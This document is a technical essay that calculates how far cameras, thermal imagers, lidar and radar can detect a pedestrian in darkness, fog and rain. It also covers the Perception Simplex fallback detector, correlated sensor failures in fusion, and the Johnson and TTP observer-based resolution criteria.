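The illuminance on the sensor is about ρE/(4N²), where E is the illuminance on the surface, ρ is the fraction of light the surface reflects and N is the f-number. At 0.2 lux, the upper limit for darkness in the US pedestrian tests, a coat that reflects 20% of the light delivers about 3 photons to each pixel of the color camera during a 1/30 s exposure, of which the pixel registers perhaps two. On an overcast day with 10,000 lux, a 4 ms exposure yields about 10,000 electrons per pixel. If the coat differs from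 its background by 20% and the read noise is 3 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 by day and 0.1 in the dark.

Headlights help at short range. A beam of 30,000 candela puts 6 lux on a pedestrian at 69 m, which gives about 60 electrons per pixel and a ratio of 1.4. Jobert and colleagues write that the reflected light decreases with the fourth power of distance, which is correct for the total light that the lens collects from the pedestrian. But the pedestrian's image also covers fewer pixels as the distance grows, so the light per pixel decreases only with the square of distance. At 138 m, each pixel would still record about 15 electrons.

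Engineers can lengthen the exposure to collect more light, but this increases motion blur. In a turn at 10° per second, an exposure of 1/30 s smears the color image over 8 pixels. Holst and Driggers cite field studies in which images became noticeably worse at exposures above 4 ms when the camera was moving a lot.

Glare lowers the signal-to-noise ratio because it adds noise without adding signal. If light from oncoming headlights scatters inside the lens and adds 1,000 electrons to every pixel, the pedestrian in our car's headlights still differs from the background by 12 electrons, but the noise grows from 8 to 33 electrons and the ratio drops from 1.4 to 0.4. Dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and faintest signals a sensor can record at once, is also limited. A pixel that holds up to 10,000 electrons and has a read noise of 3 electrons covers a ratio of about 3,300 to 1, which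 a headlight shining straight into the lens easily exceeds.

Manufacturers state the noise of a thermal camera as the temperature difference that would produce an equally large signal. For Lynred's sensor this is less than 0.05 K with an f/1 lens. The radiation reaching each pixel falls with the square of the f-number, so at f/1.2 the figure is about 0.07 K. The signal-to-noise ratio is the temperature difference between pedestrian and background divided by this figure, which is about 70 for a difference of 5 K. Darkness does not directly affect this ratio. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a review, cites a night-time pedestrian detection range of 165 m for a thermal camera, against 59 m for a near-infrared camera with its own lamp.

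Processing after capture can discard some of this sensitivity. Jobert and colleagues convert 14-bit thermal recordings to 8-bit images, which have only 256 gray levels. If these levels cover a range of 60 K, from a cold sky to a hot exhaust, each step is 0.23 K, three times the noise.

The pixels of a thermal sensor also begin to respond differently from one another over time. Many cameras correct this by closing a shutter and recording its uniform surface. Rivera Velázquez, Khoudour and colleagues (2022) report in *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions* that this interrupts the images for half a second every two to three minutes. Some of them work for a company that sells cameras without shutters, but the interruption matters because it could double the car's 0.5 s delay.

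### Fog and rain

Fog removes part of the light coming from an object and adds light that its droplets have scattered from elsewhere. Koschmieder's law describes both effects. If J is the object's brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog and D the distance, the camera records

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βD).

The coefficient β is larger in denser fog. An object's contrast against the horizon shrinks by the factor t. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so V = ln 20/β ≈ 3/β. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, uses β values of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.018 per meter for visibilities of about 50, 100 and 165 m.

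| Visibility | Contrast left at 50 m | at 69 m | at 110 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 40% | 29% | 14% |
| 100 m | 22% | 13% | 4% |
| 50 m | 5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

A person whose contrast is 20% in clear air has a contrast of only 0.3% at 69 m in the densest of these fogs. An 8-bit image cannot represent a difference this small, because one gray level is 0.4% of the full range. At night the car's headlights make the problem worse, because their light crosses the fog twice and the droplets reflect some of it back into the lens.

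In *Harnessing Optical Imaging Limit through Atmospheric Scattering Media*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a model of this kind by photographing a chart of black and white bars from 16 m away in a fog chamber. The model multiplies the chart's contrast by the MTFs of the air, lens and sensor. The bars remain readable if the result exceeds both a multiple of the noise and the smallest difference the sensor can record. For a 16-bit camera, a multiple of about 3 fitted the measurements well. With an 8-bit camera, the contrast fell below the smallest recordable difference before it reached the noise threshold. The finest readable bars depended on the camera's resolution in thin fog and on the remaining contrast in thick fog.

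Chen and colleagues averaged 200 images of a chart 5 km away outdoors, which extended the range by a factor of 1.2. The noise stopped falling after about 100 images. Simple averaging is of little use to a car because, at 100 km/h and 30 images per second, the car would travel 93 m while collecting 100 images, and everything in them would have moved.

*The research on infrared radiation affected by smoke or fog* gives a law of the same form for thermal radiation, except that fog adds its own heat radiation instead of scattered daylight. How much contrast remains depends largely on droplet size. Droplets much smaller than the 10 µm wavelength hardly scatter thermal radiation, but larger ones can weaken it about as much as they weaken visible light. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) calculates that even very dense fog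 has no significant effect on thermal transmission.

Measurements contradict this as a general claim. In *Quadsight® Vision System in Adverse Weather*, Duthon, Edelstein and colleagues (2022) placed heated plates 17 to 27 m from a thermal camera in a fog chamber in France. The contrast between the plates stayed largely unchanged at visibilities of 50 and 20 m, but at 10 m the thermal image became almost uniform, even though the droplets averaged only 0.8 µm, which should have favored the thermal camera. In the visible images, contrast fell sharply once visibility dropped below 50 m.

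Rivera Velázquez and colleagues used the same chamber to test four thermal cameras with different fields of view. The two narrowest, at 18° and 30°, remained usable down to a visibility of 13 m, and a standard detection network found the pedestrian in their images at least 90% of the time. The pedestrian was never more than 25 m away. Looking through 25 m of that fog is equivalent to looking through 69 m of fog with a visibility of 36 m. But at 69 m the pedestrian would span only about a third as many pixels, so the test does not demonstrate a range of 69 m in any fog.

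Rain in the air matters much less. Duthon and colleagues found that even 120 mm per hour, the peak of a violent European storm, had little effect on detection by either camera. Drops on the windscreen are more harmful to a color camera, because each one acts as a lens. In the tests by Jobert and colleagues, a single drop wider than about 3 mm lowered the network's confidence in a pedestrian below the 80% they required. Water is opaque to thermal radiation, so a drop in front of the thermal camera only blocks part of the beam. A 6 mm drop blocked 10% of the signal without blurring the image.

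### When a person is as warm as the background

A thermal camera measures surface temperature, and the surface of a coat can be far cooler than the body inside it. On a cold night the coat may be only a few degrees warmer than the road, but that difference is still much larger than the noise of a sensor rated at 0.07 K. During the day, sunlight warms asphalt and walls until they match the person's surface temperature and the contrast disappears, which engineers call thermal crossover. If the road gets hotter still, the person appears as a dark figure on a bright background. The contrast disappears again as the road cools in the evening.

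When the temperature difference between a pedestrian and the background is 0.2 K, the signal-to-noise ratio is below 3, however close the pedestrian is. Skin, trousers and jacket have different temperatures, so the whole person seldom vanishes at once, but the patches that remain visible may not look like a person. The ranges in Lynred's datasheet assume a difference of 2 K and no losses in the air or lens. A safety case that relies on such ranges has to exclude conditions in which the difference is smaller, or show that another sensor covers them.

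### Why a camera can detect what it cannot resolve

Sirius, the brightest star in the night sky, appears about 10,000 times smaller than the finest detail the human eye can resolve, but people can still see it because enough of its light reaches the eye to stand out against the dark sky. Two such stars close together would look like one, because resolution limits how well an observer can tell things apart. The signal-to-noise ratio limits whether the observer notices anything at all. *Infrared detector size* (Driggers, Vollmerhausen and colleagues, 2012) likewise treats resolution and signal-to-noise as the two main characteristics behind a thermal imager's performance.

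At 1.4 km, an adult pedestrian is one pixel tall in our thermal image and about a third of a pixel wide. If the person is 10 K warmer than the background, and diffraction leaves about half of the radiation in that pixel, the pixel reads 1.7 K above its neighbors. If we ignore losses in the air, this difference is more than 20 times the noise. The camera has detected something warm, but the pixel would look the same if the source were a deer or an exhaust pipe.

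An engineer therefore cannot use the Nyquist limit or a pixel count as an upper bound on detection. Shape still matters in practice because the software needs enough detail to distinguish a pedestrian from harmless objects. The amount of detail it needs depends on what else is in the scene.

### Which step limits the camera by day, at night and in fog

The table applies these calculations to an adult at 69 m, who is 5 K warmer than the background unless stated otherwise. The color camera is the one Jobert and colleagues used, and its calculations use a 20% difference in brightness. Visibility in the fog is 50 m.

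| Camera and conditions | Pixels tall | Signal-to-noise ratio per pixel | What limits detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, cool day or night | 21 | 69 | Number of pixels |
| Thermal, hot day (0.2 K difference) | 21 | 3 | Thermal contrast |
| Thermal, fog that weakens heat radiation a quarter as much as light | 21 | 25 | Number of pixels |
| Thermal, fog that weakens both equally | 21 | 1 | Fog |
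| Color, overcast day | 37 | 20 | Number of pixels |
| Color, night, in the headlights | 37 | 1.4 | Light |
| Color, night, beyond the headlights | 37 | 0.1 | Light |
| Color, fog by day | 37 | 0.3 | Fog |

The color camera has almost twice as many pixels as the thermal camera in each row across the pedestrian, but they are of little use at night. Detection is still possible at a low signal-to-noise ratio because software can combine pixels. The adult pedestrian covers about 125 pixels in the thermal image, and averaging them could improve the ratio by a factor of up to 11 if their noise is independent. Finding how much the best possible algorithm could gain requires a separate calculation.

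Speed changes the result more than any of these refinements. In the fog that weakens heat radiation and light equally, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs to detect the adult pedestrian at only 21 m if it brakes hard. At that distance the pedestrian is 69 pixels tall, and the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 1 to 20.

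## Calculating the limits of lidar and radar

A camera records light or heat from the scene. Lidar and radar send out their own signal and measure the echo, so they work in the dark and measure distance directly. But the signal has to travel out and back, and the echo weakens quickly with distance.

### Lidar range and reflectivity

A lidar times the echo of a short laser pulse, which takes 0.67 µs to return from 100 m. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, derives the power that comes back from a matte surface that faces the sensor and is larger than the beam:

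P_r = P_t·ρ·A·η·e^(−2αR) / (πR²).

Here P_t is the pulse's power, ρ the fraction of light the surface reflects, A the area of the receiving lens, η the efficiency of the optics, and α the rate at which the air weakens the beam. With the values in Guo's example (a 45 W pulse lasting 6 ns, a lens 5 cm across and 10% reflectivity), a surface 100 m away returns 0.19 µW, or about 5,000 photons.

This echo weakens only with the square of distance because the whole pulse lands on the target. If the beam is wider than the target, some of the pulse misses, and the echo falls with the fourth power of distance for a small object and with the third power for a long, thin one such as a cable. A beam that spreads by one milliradian is 10 cm wide at 100 m, so an adult's torso is wider than the beam at any distance that matters to a car.

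Range also depends on the target's reflectivity, so a range figure means little without it. Manufacturers often quote range for a target with 10% reflectivity, which represents dark clothing or dark paint. For example, the lidar in a recent British weather test has a stated range of 220 m, at which it receives at least three returns from a 10% target. In the dark, range grows with the square root of reflectivity, so the same lidar would detect a coat with 5% reflectivity only up to 156 m. In bright sunlight, range grows only with the fourth root of reflectivity, because a lighter surface also reflects more sunlight into the receiver, which raises the noise.

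### Points on target

A lidar measures distance along separate directions, so the gaps between measured points widen with distance. At an angular spacing of 0.1°, neighboring points are 0.175 m apart at 100 m. An adult 1.75 m tall and 0.5 m wide at that distance spans 10 rows and about 3 columns of points.

| Distance | Gap between points | Points on an adult |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 9 cm | 115 |
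| 69 m | 12 cm | 60 |
| 100 m | 17.5 cm | about 30 |
| 181 m | 32 cm | 9 |

The thermal camera in our example has finer spacing, at 0.07° per pixel, but each lidar point includes a distance, which helps separate a pedestrian from a wall behind them. Many lidars have coarser vertical spacing. The main lidar in Waymo's public dataset has 64 lasers spread over 20° and takes a measurement every 0.136° as it turns. If the lasers were evenly spaced, an adult at 69 m would return about 14 points instead of 60.

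Some surfaces return fewer points than this geometry suggests. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a systematic review of vehicle sensors, lists glass, water and highly absorbent materials among those that can produce missing or unusual returns.

### The detection threshold

A lidar receiver registers a rise in its signal as an echo only if it reaches a threshold, which Guo sets at five times the noise. Guo defines maximum range as the distance at which the echo's peak just equals this threshold. At that distance, random noise pulls the signal below the threshold half of the time, so the lidar misses half of the pulses. To detect 99% of them, the echo's peak has to be 7.3 times the noise, which shortens a range of 200 m to 165 m.

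A lower threshold extends the range but lets in more noise. In Guo's example the receiver compares the signal with the threshold 400 times per pulse, and the laser fires 50,000 pulses per second. This gives the following trade:

| Threshold (multiple of the noise) | False points per second | Change in range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21,000 | +29% |
| 4 | 630 | +12% |
| 5 | 6 | none |
| 6 | 0.02 | −9% |

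Software can discard isolated false returns by requiring several points close together. That works well at 50 m, where more than a hundred points land on an adult, but at 181 m the same filter may remove the pedestrian's points.

### Radar range and resolution

Radar sends out radio waves, at about 77 GHz in most cars. Its beam is much wider than a pedestrian, so the echo spreads out on both legs of the trip and falls with the fourth power of distance:

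P_r = P_t·G²·λ²·σ / ((4π)³·R⁴).

G describes how strongly the antenna concentrates its power in one direction, λ is the wavelength, and σ is the radar cross-section, which measures how strongly an object reflects the signal back to the radar. Doubling the range takes 16 times the power. If a car has 100 times the cross-section of a pedestrian, the radar can detect the car about three times as far away as the pedestrian.

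Radar separates objects well by distance. *Neural Network-Based Multi-Target Detection within Correlated Heavy-Tailed Clutter* (Feintuch, Permuter and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard formula for range resolution, c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the radar covers. A bandwidth of 1 GHz gives a range resolution of 0.15 m.

Radar resolution is far worse sideways than in distance. The smallest angle an antenna can resolve, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 mm, so an antenna 10 cm wide resolves about 0.039 radians, or 2.2°. At 100 m this blurs an object over about 4 m, which is wider than a lane. The radar may therefore not show whether a pedestrian is in the road or on the pavement, even if it measures their distance to within a hand's width.

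Radar can use motion to separate objects that are too close together to resolve by angle. The Doppler effect shifts the frequency of an echo in proportion to the object's speed toward or away from the radar. The smallest difference in speed that the radar can resolve is λ/(2T), where λ is the wavelength and T is the observation time. With 20 ms of observation this is 0.1 m/s, so a pedestrian walking toward the car at 1.4 m/s is easy to separate from a parked van. A pedestrian crossing at a right angle is much harder to separate because, apart from their swinging arms and legs, they have almost no speed along the radar's line of sight.

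Stationary objects cause a related problem. Those straight ahead of a moving car all approach it at almost exactly the car's own speed. At 100 km/h, two stationary objects 2.2° apart, one of them dead ahead, differ by only 0.02 m/s, which is too little for Doppler to separate them. The echo of a bridge or an overhead sign can therefore look like that of a stopped truck. Many driver-assistance systems ignore or discount stationary echoes to avoid braking for bridges and drain covers, so they risk ignoring the truck too. A taller and wider antenna reduces the ambiguity itself.

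Feintuch and colleagues explain that a conventional radar detector compares the energy in each cell of distance and speed with a threshold based on neighboring cells. This keeps the rate of false alarms steady when the background changes, but a strong echo can hide a weak one next to it. For example, if the threshold is 14 times the average of 16 neighboring cells and a pedestrian's fluctuating echo averages 100 times the noise, the radar detects the pedestrian 87% of the time. If a parked car fills one of those neighboring cells with an echo 400 times the noise, the threshold rises 26-fold and detection drops to about 3%.

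This loss comes from the detection method, so it is not a physical limit. Feintuch and colleagues trained a neural network on the radar signal before the usual processing. The network detected more targets than conventional methods in most of their tests, which included recorded echoes from the surface of Lake Ontario.

### Measured losses in fog, rain and spray

Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. If a lidar reaches R₀ in clear air, its range R in fog satisfies

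R·e^(βR) = R₀,

where β is the fog coefficient from the camera calculation. For a lidar with a clear-air range of 220 m, this gives 66 m at a visibility of 165 m, 50 m at 100 m and 32 m at 50 m. Even the thinnest of these fogs leaves slightly less than the 69 m that a car needs to stop from 100 km/h. The droplets also reflect light themselves. In the simulator behind *FogDrive*, a false point appears near the car wherever the fog's echo is stronger than the object's.

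Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, uses unwanted echoes from fog to estimate how far a lidar can see. A car with two roof-mounted lidars drove through dense artificial fog on a closed track. Software fitted a line to the logarithm of the fog's echo strength between 0.5 and 3 m from the sensor, and the slope gives β. Two recordings gave 0.21 to 0.22 per meter, which Lee converts to a detection range of 17 to 19 m. A car that can see 18 m may drive at 46 km/h if it brakes hard after a 0.5 s delay.

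A car needs such an estimate to slow down to match its sensors' limits, but the evidence for this one is thin. The conversion divides 3.912 by β, but that constant corresponds to 2% remaining contrast, not the 5% stated in the paper. The constant for 5% would give about 14 m. The estimates were off by 1.99 m on average across six runs, but Lee got that figure by fitting a regression to the same runs, leaving out one at a time, not by using the physical formula alone.

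Fog should barely affect radar, because radar's wavelength is about a hundred times the diameter of even a large fog droplet. *FogDrive* leaves its radar data unchanged for this reason. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) does the same for both fog and rain, citing studies that found negligible effects, but the effect of heavy rain is not negligible.

For *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) pointed radar, lidar and cameras at fixed targets up to 250 m away at a weather research site in England from 2022 to 2024. In a downpour that peaked at 112 mm per hour and included some hail, the radar echo from a target at 175 m fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal strength. As the rain varied that day, the echo weakened by about 0.16 decibels for each additional millimeter per hour of rainfall.

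If all of this loss occurs in the air, a radar that detects a pedestrian at 100 m in dry weather would still reach about 95 m in rain of 10 mm per hour, but only 65 m in the downpour. It is therefore reasonable to treat radar as weatherproof in ordinary rain, but dangerous to do so in the heaviest rain.

Some of the loss comes from water on surfaces rather than in the air. In fog, the radar echoes grew weaker through the morning while visibility stayed roughly constant, which Smith and colleagues attribute to water collecting on the sensor and the targets. The lidar's echo strength followed visibility closely when visibility was below about 750 m. In light rain it followed neither visibility nor rain rate, and drops on the camera's window did as much harm as heavy rain in the air. These results come from one day of rain and two of fog, and the lidar targets were highly reflective and within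 50 m, so the results don't establish how far away lidar could detect a person in a dark coat.

Road dirt and spray from other vehicles also collect on a sensor's cover. *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* describes a laboratory method that isolates the effect of this contamination by putting controlled amounts of dust and moisture on a 4 mm plastic plate in front of a radar. An outdoor test with fixed sensors cannot easily isolate this effect, and it has no traffic to throw up spray.

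Even the amount of rain is hard to establish. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports that a German outdoor test facility set to 50 mm per hour produced about 31. Driving datasets may not record the amount. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) had to identify rain in one widely used dataset from the word "rain" in scene descriptions, which does not distinguish a cloudburst from a wet road. A safety case that cites a successful test "in heavy rain" needs the measured rate, the distance and the state of the sensor's cover.

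### Perception Simplex: a detector with limits stated in advance

The range equations give upper limits on detection performance. A lower limit normally has to come from testing, because nobody can work out in advance what a neural network will do with the data. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives a lower limit mathematically for a lidar detector simple enough to analyze.

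The simple detector runs alongside the neural network that normally drives the car. It detects obstacles without classifying them, since a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. If the detector finds an obstacle in the car's path that the network missed, the car brakes.

The detector works up each vertical column of lidar points, starting with a point on the road, and calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is 0°, and on an upright surface it is 90°. The detector marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10°.

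Bansal and colleagues prove that this method cannot miss an upright obstacle if two neighboring beams in a column hit it. If α is the slope from the last road point to the first point on the obstacle, the slope first changes by α and then by 90° − α. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the detector finds it when α exceeds 10°. The same approach covers leaning obstacles, raised ones such as a truck's trailer, sloping roads and small errors in measured distance.

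The result is a minimum height for each distance. For the lidar in Waymo's dataset, this minimum stays below 0.5 m out to 75 m, so a standing adult is tall enough throughout that range. The stopping formula then converts the detector's guaranteed range into a maximum safe speed. Bansal and colleagues calculate a maximum of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for their simulation, which uses a coarser lidar and the back of a car as the obstacle. That speed corresponds to a guaranteed range of 21 m, although the simulated lidar reaches 100 m. When they made the network ignore a stationary car in simulated runs below that speed, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the start.

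The speed limit assumes a delay of 0.01 s. In the same study, the simple detector and its checks took up to 0.048 s, not counting the time the lidar needs to complete a scan or the brakes need to respond. With a total delay of 0.5 s, the safe speed drops to 52 km/h.

The proof also depends on assumptions about the scene:

- Every beam that hits a solid object within range returns a recordable echo. This excludes dense fog and heavy rain, as well as surfaces that absorb the laser or let it through.
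- The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it, which takes about 17 cm at 75 m.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. For the Waymo lidar, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 m.
- The obstacle is stationary or moving away.

A very dark coat may violate the first assumption, and a pedestrian stepping into the road violates the last, so the guarantee does not always cover our pedestrian. It also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps group the points and filter out noise, and an error there could still remove a real obstacle.

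For fog, Bansal and colleagues suggest reducing the range in proportion to the attenuation coefficient, which would shrink 75 m to 75 cm in dense fog. This rule is safe, but the car could not drive with so short a range. The rule ignores the fact that the echo weakens with distance even in clear air. If their coefficient for fog, 10, is per kilometer, the equation for R above gives about 47 m.

Bansal and colleagues also checked the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. Of 7,565 labeled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. Manual inspection attributed 153 of the other 163 cases to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split into pieces, leaving a final count of zero misses. The same obstacles appear in many successive frames, so there were far fewer than 7,565 independent trials, and the result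 does not support the 0.04% upper bound on the miss rate that the 3/n rule would give for that many.

This protection causes unnecessary braking. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) reports simulations with an obstacle in the next lane, in which the original design completed the route in only 1 of 10 runs. The car completed 7 of 10 when the simple detector could use the network's lane markings to judge whether the obstacle was in the way. The argument that this change is still safe treats lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But both come from one network using the same camera and lidar data, so low sun or a dirty sensor could make them fail together.

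### Sensor fusion and shared causes of failure

Most automated vehicles combine several sensors. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) explains that manufacturers fuse sensors that work at different wavelengths to compensate for the weaknesses of each. The distance at which the combined sensors can detect a pedestrian depends on how the software uses their data.

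A car that brakes when either of two sensors reports a pedestrian has the longer of their two ranges, but also the false alarms of both. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms but limits the car to the shorter range. Software can also combine weak signals from the sensors before deciding whether a pedestrian is there. With two identical lidars whose noise is independent, this raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of at most √2, which extends the range by 19%.

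Sensors can also measure different parts of an object's position. At 69 m, a 1 GHz radar measures distance to 0.15 m but sideways position only to 2.7 m, while one pixel of the thermal camera covers 8 cm sideways but gives no direct distance. Together they can place a pedestrian in the car's lane. If fog blinds the camera, the radar still detects something ahead but cannot show which lane it is in. The pair can therefore place a pedestrian in a lane only within the range of the shorter-range sensor.

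A tempting calculation multiplies miss rates. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in only 0.01% of cases. Heavy rain breaks this assumption because it affects both at once. Suppose such rain accounts for 1% of encounters. Each sensor misses half of the pedestrians in it and 0.5% otherwise:

| Who misses the pedestrian | Other weather | Heavy rain | Overall | Overall if misses were independent |
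|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given sensor | 0.5% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Both sensors | 0.0025% | 25% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| All of three such sensors | 0.00001% | 12.5% | 0.13% | 0.0001% |

Together, the two sensors miss 25 times as many pedestrians as multiplying their individual miss rates suggests, even though they fail independently within each kind of weather. By the same calculation, a third sensor would cut the misses by a factor of 100, but it only halves them.

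Such shared causes occurred in the British measurements. After the heavy rain, the radar, lidar and camera all took time to recover, probably because their windows and the targets were still wet. Equipment can also fail together for reasons other than weather. During one of the fog events, a power cut disabled two of the site's three visibility meters. In a car, the failure of a shared power supply or computer can have the same effect.

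In the example, excluding heavy rain from the ODD would reduce joint misses to 0.0025%, but the car would have to recognize when the rain becomes too heavy. Even with five instruments on site, Smith and colleagues measured the rain rate in the downpour with an uncertainty of up to about 20 mm per hour. They conclude that weather limits alone are not enough and that vehicles also need to assess how well their sensors are working.

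Unless lidar and radar misses are independent, testers have to measure directly how often both sensors miss the same pedestrian. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that this happens with at most 0.01% of pedestrians takes 30,000 trials without a joint miss. Heavy rain has to be as common in those trials as it is on the road.

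## Resolution criteria measured on human observers

Engineers can calculate from physics how many pixels cover a pedestrian and how much noise each one has, but not whether anyone would notice the pedestrian in the image. Military engineers faced the same problem in the 1950s, when they had to work out how sharp a night-vision device must be for a soldier to find a tank with it. They tested people, and the thresholds they measured became the usual way to predict the range of a military camera.

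### Johnson's line-pair thresholds

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked at a US Army laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, published thresholds for nine military targets: seven vehicles, a howitzer and a standing soldier. His observers looked at scale models through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light. Donohue's *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (1991) describes the procedure. Johnson moved the target away until the observer could barely detect it. He then placed a pattern of dark and light bars at the same distance and with the same contrast, and made the bars finer until the observer could barely tell them apart. The threshold was the number of line pairs, or cycles, that fitted across the target's smallest dimension. Johnson repeated this for three harder tasks.

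The bars substitute for the target, so an engineer who knows the finest bars people can see through a device can predict how far away they will detect a tank, without taking one into the field.

The last two columns of the table apply Johnson's thresholds to our thermal camera and a person 0.5 m wide, counting two pixels per line pair. Johnson did not define the four tasks, so the descriptions follow Lucien Biberman's definitions from 1973.

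| Task | What the observer can tell | Line pairs, average of nine targets | Line pairs, standing soldier | Distance, using the average | Distance, using the soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 1.5 | 206 m | 137 m |
| Orientation | Which way it is facing | 1.4 ± 0.35 | 1.8 | 147 m | 114 m |
| Recognition | Its class, such as truck or person | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 3.8 | 51 m | 54 m |
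| Identification | Its type, such as pickup truck or policeman | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 8.0 | 32 m | 26 m |

At 50 m the person is 8.2 pixels wide, or about 4 line pairs, which is close to the recognition threshold. The width shrinks to one line pair, the average detection threshold, at 206 m. But the soldier, the only target in Johnson's set that resembles a pedestrian, took 1.5 line pairs to detect, which is outside the spread Johnson gave for the average. Using the soldier's threshold shortens the detection range by a third.

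Each of these thresholds marks a 50% chance of success. Johnson and Walter Lawson extended the method to thermal cameras in 1974 and lowered the recognition threshold from 4 to 3. They described the thresholds as "representative values" and warned against treating them as rigid. Donohue adds that Johnson published no raw data and said little about his observers or the backgrounds, so nobody can calculate how accurate the averages are.

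### Turning line pairs into a probability

A car needs much better than even odds of detecting a pedestrian. The Army's Night Vision Laboratory therefore offers a more useful tool, a curve that extends each threshold to other success rates. If N is the number of line pairs that an observer can resolve across the target, and N₅₀ is the threshold for the task, the probability of success is

P = (N/N₅₀)^E / (1 + (N/N₅₀)^E), with E = 2.7 + 0.7·(N/N₅₀).

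A 90% chance of success takes 1.75 times as many line pairs as a 50% chance, and a 99% chance takes 2.7 times as many. With the soldier's detection threshold, our camera has a 50% chance of detection at 137 m, 90% at 78 m and 99% at 51 m. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs 69 m to stop, so the 50% range is about twice the stopping distance, but the 99% range is too short.

The upper end of the curve is also uncertain. Leachtenauer (2003), in *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited*, notes that other publications use a fixed exponent E of 1.73 or 3.73. With E = 1.73, a 90% chance requires 3.56 times the threshold, which reduces the 90% range from 78 m to 39 m.

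These distances also rest on a shortcut. Burgener (2021), in *A Survey and Comparison of Various Optical Performance Metrics*, points out that equating a line pair with two pixels ignores the target's contrast, blur and losses in the air. Johnson and Lawson's method for thermal cameras allows for them. Testers measure the smallest temperature difference at which an observer can make out four bars through the camera, and repeat this for finer and finer bars. An engineer then estimates how much warmer the target is than its background, reduces this difference to allow for the air, and looks up the finest bars that an observer could see at that difference. If these bars have f cycles per milliradian, a target h meters wide at a distance of R kilometers spans

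N = f·h/R

line pairs. The pixels of our camera allow at most 0.41 cycles per milliradian, which puts 3.0 line pairs across a pedestrian at 69 m. Suppose that on a warm evening the temperature difference is so small that an observer can see only 0.2 cycles per milliradian. The same pedestrian then spans 1.4 line pairs, although the pixel count has not changed.

The calculated range also depends on which dimension of the target is used. In 1990 the Army introduced a model called ACQUIRE, which replaced the target's smallest dimension with the square root of its visible area and lowered the thresholds to 0.75 for detection, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification. For a person 1.75 m tall and 0.5 m wide, the square root of the area is 0.94 m. The distance at which our camera meets the recognition threshold rises from 51 m to 128 m for the same camera and person. An engineer who combines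 the threshold from one version with the dimension from the other will get a range that neither version supports.

### Contrast above the threshold of vision

Johnson's method describes a camera by a single number, the finest pattern an observer can see at the target's contrast. It predicts the same range for two cameras with the same limit, even if one shows coarser details much more clearly. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004) proposed a replacement that takes the coarser details into account in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*.

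Their calculation starts from the contrast threshold function, CTF(ξ), which is the lowest contrast at which an observer using the camera can see a pattern of ξ cycles per milliradian. It includes the camera's blur and noise, the display and the observer's own eyesight. If C is the target's contrast after losses in the air, the metric is

TTP = ∫ √(C / CTF(ξ)) dξ,

taken over every ξ for which C is greater than CTF(ξ). Putting 1 in place of the square root would give Johnson's number. The square root gives credit for contrast above the threshold, but with diminishing returns. Suppose that two cameras both show patterns of up to 2 cycles per milliradian, and that the target's contrast is 4 times the threshold throughout this range in one camera and 9 times in the other. Johnson's method rates them equally. Their TTP values are 4 and 6, so the second camera should have 1.5 times the range.

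The rest of the method resembles Johnson's. The number of resolved cycles is N = √A·TTP/R, where A is the target's visible area. The probability curve has the same form as before, with an exponent of 1.51 + 0.24·(N/V₅₀). The threshold V₅₀ depends on the task and has to come from experiments or comparison with similar tasks.

To test the TTP metric, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs trained soldiers to identify 12 tracked military vehicles from 12 angles. The soldiers all scored at least 95% on a preliminary test. In each experiment, about 15 soldiers then tried to name the vehicles in several hundred images with added blur, added noise or reduced contrast. The metric explained 94% of the variation in success rates, against 72% for Johnson's method. Its predictions were off by 5 percentage points on average and 21 at worst, compared with 10 and 32 for Johnson's.

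The new metric also did better on images from cameras with coarsely spaced pixels, for which Johnson's method was consistently pessimistic. Johnson's method also cannot handle digital sharpening, because it raises the contrast of details that were already visible without necessarily revealing finer ones. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, report that the new metric also worked for recognition. The evidence that the new metric beats Johnson's method is strong, although it comes from the laboratory that designed the metric. An error of up to 21 percentage points is still far too large to support a claim that a car misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians.

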